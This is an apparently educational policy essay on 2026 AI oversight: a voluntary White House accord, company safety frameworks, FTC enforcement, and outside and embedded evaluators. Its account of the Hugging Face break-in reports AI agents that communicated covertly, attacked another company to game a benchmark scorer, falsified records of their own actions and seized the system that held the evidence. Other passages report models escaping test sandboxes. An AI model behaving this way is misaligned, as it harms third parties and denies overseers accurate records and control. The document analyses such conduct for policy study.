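Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, objects to the choice itself. She told reporters in September that people have talked about AI risk for too long as if either everything is going to die or it doesn't really matter. This is compatible with her warning two months earlier, in the UN release, of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species". Some measures address both ordinary failures and severe threats. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer from both software faults and AI-assisted attacks, and an office that collects incident reports can record both a wrong translation and an escaped AI agent. But when a testing team has to choose between them, somebody must decide whose harm comes first, and a survey of experts can't make that decision legitimate.

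## Company self-checks under the White House accord of 2026

In practice, developers are the first to decide which harms to look for. Each large developer has a safety framework, and its staff test mainly for the dangers listed there. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed an accord that promises more checks on this work. But the companies still do most of the checking themselves, and the accord contains no penalty for doing it badly.

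### How a safety framework works

A framework names a danger, sets a capability threshold for it and ties safeguards to the threshold. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a danger goes on the main list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI listed three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It removed persuasion, which had been on the 2023 list, without needing outside approval. Because a danger must be measurable, a harm that nobody yet knows how to test for stays off the main list, however severe it might be.

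Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

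Because the thresholds are defined in words, staff have to interpret the test results. Tern, the invented model that produced working attacks on industrial software in 7 percent of attempts, might or might not count as High, depending on how well defended the targets were and how much the testers helped. An internal safety group would make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders would decide.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, had the same structure and a stricter consequence. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse. The company promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around published safety plans and risk reports and dropped that promise. Semafor reported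 in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A respectable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous capability from less careful people. But nearly every developer can make that argument, because few are far ahead. The new condition is also harder to apply, since Anthropic can test its own safeguards but can only guess at its rivals' unreleased models. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a milder exception, which allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and kept its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

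### What the six companies signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it covers today's models. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which signed similar pledges under President Biden in 2023, are not among the six.

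The one-page accord describes four layers of control, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each layer leaves much to the company's discretion.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Which tests to run, and which results are bad enough to act on |
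| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how much access they get and who sees their findings |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | What it must do about a serious finding |

The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That last item reflects disclosures over the summer by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about tests in which models reached systems they were not supposed to reach. The list begins with "areas like", so a company may add to it, but it leaves out most of the eight risks in the International AI Safety Report, including fraud, manipulation and the effects on jobs.

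The accord sets no technical standards, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and provides no penalties, as the National Law Review points out. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audits. The signatories will instead "meet regularly" to write their own standards. This carries a legal risk, because rivals who agree on how to run their businesses can break competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

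The companies and the White House named some risks together. Each company sets its own limits, organises the checks and enforces the results through its own board. The only outsider in these steps is an auditor picked by the company.

The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the negotiator argues, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a sentence. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the signatories also declare in the closing lines that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's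 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Still, it is hard to hold a company to a promise to have "robust" controls.

### The December milestones

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord had no deadlines until administration officials met the six companies on 3 December. Reuters gives the milestones from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

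These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. The milestones require little else, and none requires anyone to finish an audit. A company may hire its auditor a month before the standards for the audit exist, and the board committee may review compliance with standards that are only days old. Many developers also had internal safety teams before the accord, so part of the December deadline requires nothing new of them.

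### Can anyone enforce a voluntary promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It may also have slight legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal analysis, made this argument about the Biden pledges four days after the White House announced them.

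The FTC applies a three-part test for deception, discussed in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. If Tern's developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, and a water utility bought Tern partly for that reason, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

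There are precedents for treating broken promises this way. The FTC brought cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, two health companies, for allegedly sharing personal data they had promised to keep confidential. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has also warned companies that sell access to their AI models to keep their commitments to customers, regardless of how or where they made them. The FTC's (2025) list of its AI cases includes orders that made companies substantiate their claims about AI safety, and an action against NGL Labs for allegedly claiming falsely that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying.

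A case based on the accord would be harder to make. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on an FTC proposal about the accuracy of chatbots, reviewed what the major AI providers tell their users and concluded that the agency might have no viable deception case. A case based on vague safety promises could have the same problem. The people at risk also may not be customers who relied on those promises. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did not happen because the company had relied on a statement by OpenAI.

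Deception law also penalizes only false statements, not the underlying danger. A developer that makes no promises can't break one, and a developer that openly withdraws a promise deceives nobody about its future conduct, so Anthropic's public rewrite of its policy would be hard to challenge as deceptive. If the FTC became very strict about safety promises, companies might make fewer of them. For a first deception, the agency can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company violates it.

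The FTC must also be willing to act. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation, as Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* recounts. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. He would therefore be policing promises that his administration negotiated and praised. But an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an inquiry that began before the accord.

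Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, thinks the executives talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum. In *Slippery slop*, she lists laws that apply whether or not a company has promised anything. Product liability covers defective or dangerous goods, negligence law covers careless conduct, and consumer law forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. These laws would suit a victim like Hugging Face better than a deception case would, but they mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

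### Bad news from the company itself

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a company can report an unwelcome result about its own product. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

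The next decision probably cost more. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Companies rarely gain from announcing that a product has failed, so these findings deserve more trust than a clean result would. This applies less to Astra, because warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises its capability. Yet OpenAI began to release Astra two days after placing it at Critical. OpenAI had itself defined that level, decided that Astra had reached it and judged the safeguards good enough for a launch. It may have been right each time, but outsiders can't check that from its announcements alone. Nor can anyone count how often developers have found a problem and launched anyway,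 because those cases seldom become public.

Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that companies discovered virtually all of that year's cases of misbehaving agents after the fact. He argues that, by the companies' own account, the early-warning systems they had built since 2023 failed.

### How competition wears promises down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asks Washington to support an international way of slowing development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Tern's developer and a rival have each found a safety problem,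 and each can launch now or delay for three months. The table gives the developer's costs in millions of dollars, counting lost sales and expected damage from accidents. The rival faces the same costs.

| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 100 | 500 |
| Developer launches | 50 | 300 |

If the rival delays, the developer loses $50 million by launching and $100 million by delaying. If the rival launches, the developer loses $300 million by launching and $500 million by delaying. The developer therefore launches in either case. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and lose $300 million each, when they would have lost $100 million each by both delaying. A promise to delay doesn't change these costs, but a fine of more than $200 million for launching would make delay cheaper whatever the rival does. Lawsuits or a loss of customers' trust could have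 the same effect if they cost enough, and they are the best hope for a voluntary accord. They may also help explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in a competitive market, since another accident after the break-in at Hugging Face would have been much more expensive.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises under pressure. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Anthropic's February rewrite fits that description. But companies can also change thresholds because they have better evidence, so counting revisions alone exaggerates the problem.

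The 2023 pledges, which offer a longer test, did some good. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on security testing and research into societal risks, but said public reporting needed more work. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. That did not break the pledges, but it suggests that the companies felt free to reconsider them under a new administration.

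Spending commitments may make the next promise harder to keep. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of that, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which opposes the company's plan to sell shares to the public. On those figures, Anthropic would owe roughly $414 billion even if its own safety team recommended a long pause.

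A company under this kind of pressure would also choose its own auditor. The National Law Review accepts that such an auditor can do a meaningful review, but argues that its credibility depends on safeguards for independence that the accord doesn't contain. Legislators in Illinois and California have taken up the question of who should pay the auditor. The auditor's access to information matters as much. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear the same treatment may tell an auditor less.

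### Flexibility or public authority

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute defends the accord as in many ways a positive step. Developers can choose auditors who suit their systems, and the FTC could still act against a company that broke its public commitments. But he has doubts about how long the arrangement will last. According to the National Law Review, a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful longer.

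This is a good argument for leaving the methods open, but not for making compliance optional. Congress could require every frontier developer to have an independent audit, let the auditors work out the tests, and fine any company that refused. The signatories themselves wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law. The one real advantage of voluntary rules is speed. The companies agreed on theirs within months of the summer's incidents.

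Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued against self-regulation in several articles for the Brookings Institution. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, he objects that the companies define the scope of their own oversight. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, about an earlier Trump plan, he writes that "Power does not regulate itself." He wants publicly accountable democratic institutions to write the rules. Google and Meta, both signatories, donate to Brookings, but Wheeler is arguing against their position. Ramos argues more narrowly, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society should accept.

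Defenders of the accord can reply that the federal government isn't ready to take over. Sanger describes the federal testing institute that Biden created as a bit player in the current debates. This practical objection is serious, but it supports the accord only as a stopgap. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden team already knew voluntary pledges would not be enough.

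Lawfare describes a compromise modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The industry would write binding rules, which the government could approve or change. Most large developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk, but the forum has no legal powers. Membership is voluntary, and Musk's xAI has not joined. For the scheme to work, membership would have to be compulsory, because if one developer could launch without delay, all the others would have a reason to do the same.

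## Outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in

Two months before the White House accord promised an external auditor, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate an accident. In July 2026 its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Three researchers from two non-profits spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They learned a good deal, but OpenAI set the terms of their investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised evaluators longer stays and freer access, and most of the dispute is now about what those promises mean.

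### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem early. The behaviour behind the attack emerged in its research environment more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. Staff opened a security inquiry the next day and paused some tests, but OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, as the timeline published by Redwood Research shows.

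In the restarted tests, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, entered its servers and read private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that most of these were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and that they were running under reduced safeguards.

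Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to the programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

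OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and announced on 29 July that two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. It gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

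### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of AI. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300. They also received the agents' messages and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

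OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of the affair and its plans to prevent another one. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. In return, the investigators state on the first page whether OpenAI removed anything important without this being disclosed in the text. They wrote that it had not. Such a statement is useful because it makes it harder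 for a company to hide that it has kept a fact secret.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Even unpaid investigators have a reason to be tactful if they depend on developers for future invitations.

### What the outsiders learned

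Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as set. They had worked out the answers anyway, and these would have earned full marks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. In July, OpenAI had said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Hiding the answers better would probably not have stopped the attack, but removing the impossible exercises, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the benchmark, might have.

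Agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified steps, all of them small experiments. This is a problem for any overseer, because a later investigator would rely on the same records.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the most damaging information about OpenAI's conduct, which came from the company itself. OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The outside investigators did not examine this because it was beyond their scope, although several OpenAI researchers told them that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. They also did not test OpenAI's claim that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident, though in their opinion the company's filters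 against hacking would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The volume of material was a more basic limit. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than seven years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an analysis agent did not explicitly describe a plainly deceptive act as deceptive.

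Those analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They think it unlikely that the attacking agents altered some of the evidence, but they could not rule that out either, because by 19 July agents had gained control of the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI did not copy it until the next day. They estimate that they saw a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Their account of what happened there is therefore fairly reliable, though their impressions of why the agents acted are less certain.

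On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong accepted the investigators' work but objected to OpenAI taking credit for the investigation's independence when its terms were so restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Some proposals in Congress would go further and let the government shut down a model.

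### Evaluators who are already inside

METR also wants deeper investigations in which outsiders can run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But an investigator who arrives after an accident has to work with whatever evidence remains.

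On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having evaluators inside the company before anything goes wrong. They would have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei also said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day.

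Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It conceded that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom it may interview |
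| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do what people intend | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

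The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the partners are credible and the work is valuable but falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. That is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face attack followed a decision to restart the tests. An expert who studies a model's motives for four months could miss a decision like that.

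### Access, time and money

OpenAI says its assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That may be enough to answer a narrow technical question, but an evaluator who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs things like internal messages and the freedom to choose whom to question. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the outside teams. OpenAI has a security reason to vet people who will see unreleased models, but if it can reject them without giving a reason, it could also turn away someone known for asking unpleasant questions.

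Staff may also be afraid to answer. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and were worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported. An interview programme would be more credible if the company promised in writing not to punish staff for what they tell an evaluator.

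Even with better access, evaluators could not be certain of their conclusions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's settings. That is a reason to let evaluators watch how staff use a model day to day, which a test before release can't show.

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks. A short stay gives evaluators less time to make friends and adopt the company's assumptions. But a company that knows when the evaluators will leave can postpone an awkward decision until they have gone. A non-renewable term of a year or two that the company could not cut short would reduce both problems. It would cost more, and few organisations have enough specialists to spare.

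Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funds. The two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Suppose Tern's developer pays a consulting firm $5 million to evaluate Tern, and the same firm earns $100 million a year helping clients install it. A negative report would endanger the $100 million, so having a neutral fund pay the $5 million would make little difference.

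METR avoids that problem by refusing fees, but it still depends on being invited. Goodfire is an unusual case because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. He still thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

### The last word on publication

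None of these evaluators can delay a launch. Their main leverage is telling the public what they found, so the right to publish matters more for them than for an inspector who can shut down a factory.

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Amodei had promised the opposite three weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

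Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, since a newcomer may not know what a rival could learn from a particular detail. But it gives the company the most control over the evaluators who have had the least chance to prove their independence. Newcomers who hope to become trusted partners also have a reason to accommodate the company from the start.

The companies also worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion is to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, which could discourage a nervous witness from speaking. Another is to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would stop them from comparing one company's practices with another's, which is one of the best ways to notice that something is wrong.

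An opinion article in Financial Express proposes separating technical details that could do harm from findings that would only embarrass the company. Suppose an evaluator embedded with Tern's developer drafts three sentences. The first explains, step by step, how Tern broke into a pump controller. The second describes the training data that made Tern good at it. The third reports that managers saw the result two weeks before launch and went ahead anyway. The public version should leave out the first sentence because it would help an attacker, but the company should have no power to remove the third, which would help only the public.

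The sentence about training data is harder, because it could both help a rival and explain the danger. OpenAI has already removed some context about how the main model in the Hugging Face attack had been trained and used, citing intellectual property. The removed context may well have been a trade secret, but training is also one of the first places to look for the cause of the agents' behaviour, and readers can't tell how much they are missing.

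The article suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide which dangerous details to withhold, while the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and any serious disagreement stay on the record. The same procedure could work for trade secrets. The company could not choose the reviewer on its own, and the reviewer would need a deadline, because a finding about a model loses much of its value once millions of people are using the model.

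The agreement between Apollo and OpenAI partly protects Apollo's freedom to report what it finds. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The agreement's weak point is the rule on interviews, which bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had skipped a test and Apollo couldn't establish this independently, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

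Transluce's restriction on publishing results about internal-only models would have been a bigger obstacle last summer, because an internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

A court does not need a company's consent in this way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may be able to demand documents that no embedded evaluator was allowed to read.

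### What happened to Meta's Oversight Board

Technology companies have tried paying for their own independent critics before. Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a Board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of her colleagues, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue that an overseer needs the power to make binding decisions, money that the company can't take back, and control over its own membership. It should also apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, and publish both its decisions and the company's responses.

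The embedded evaluators meet few of these conditions. They have no binding power, OpenAI approves many of their team members, and a developer can rewrite the safety framework they might judge it against. They do better on publication, at least where a contract lets them explain what they could not check.

The Board's record is mixed. It has made more than 300 recommendations over five years, and Meta has implemented 75 percent of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. That is a respectable share for non-binding recommendations, but minor and major changes count equally towards it. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme without consulting the Board, whose co-chair said the change came as a surprise. A coalition of more than 250 civil society groups and campaigners then urged the members to resign, according to Engadget's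 *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Meta later considered ending the Board's funding before granting it $13 million to continue until at least 2028.

An AI developer could follow the same pattern, accepting three-quarters of its evaluators' advice on how to design tests while deciding alone whether to launch. The evaluators also have a harder job than the Board. Anyone can look at a disputed post and judge Meta's decision, but the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to the developer, so outsiders can't easily see when an evaluator has missed something. Even Yoshino and Lemos, who are Board members and so have some reason to think well of it, want laws as well as company oversight.

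### When outside testing causes the accident

Outside testers can also cause harm. In 2026, AI models reached real companies during testing run by an outside firm. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and METR is now investigating, according to Tom's Guide.

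To find out how dangerous a model is, testers often remove some of its safeguards and ask it to attack something, which makes the testing itself risky. If an outside firm builds a copy of a water utility's network for Tern to attack and forgets to disconnect it from the internet, Tern may attack a real utility that never agreed to the test. The developer supplied the model and the firm built the network, so each can blame the other.

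This means that a good reputation for research is not enough to qualify a firm for hazardous tests. It does not make developers safer testers, since OpenAI's staff were running the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Before a hazardous test begins, someone other than the people running it should check that the environment is sealed. The contract should name who watches the model, who can stop the run, and who must warn and compensate a victim. An independent evaluator should also have to publish reports of its own accidents, on the same terms it would demand from a developer.

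## Disclosure and incident reports under California's SB 53

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided whom to invite, what to show them and what they could publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, leaves less of this to the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law written specifically for the safety of frontier AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report certain accidents to the state. But the law sets no limit on what a model may do, and it defines reportable accidents so narrowly that most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 probably did not qualify.

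### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a kill switch, and would have clarified their liability for harm (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of scholars to work out what the state should do instead.

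*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know more about their models than officials do, so the state should draw on their expertise. But it should also make them publish what they do about the risks, and outsiders should be able to check it. The reason for checking is partly historical. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies had internal evidence of climate risks while misrepresenting the data in public. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but their position is similar, since the people with the best information may also have the most to lose by sharing it.

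Disclosure also addresses the evidence dilemma that Bengio's international group described, in which legislators must either act early on thin evidence or wait while people stay exposed. Suppose legislators suspect that someone could use Tern's skill at finding software flaws to attack a waterworks. If they ban it at once and later learn that utilities repair such flaws within days, they have needlessly kept a useful repair tool off the market. If they wait for an attack, a city loses its water before they act. A disclosure law lets them act early without choosing a limit. The developer has to write down how it tests Tern and tell the state if something goes badly wrong, so the legislators will know more when they do choose. The drawback is that, until then, disclosure protects people only to the extent that companies behave better when they have to describe their behaviour.

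### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total. If Tern's developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

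A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Must publish one and comply with it |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them |
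| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Must send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
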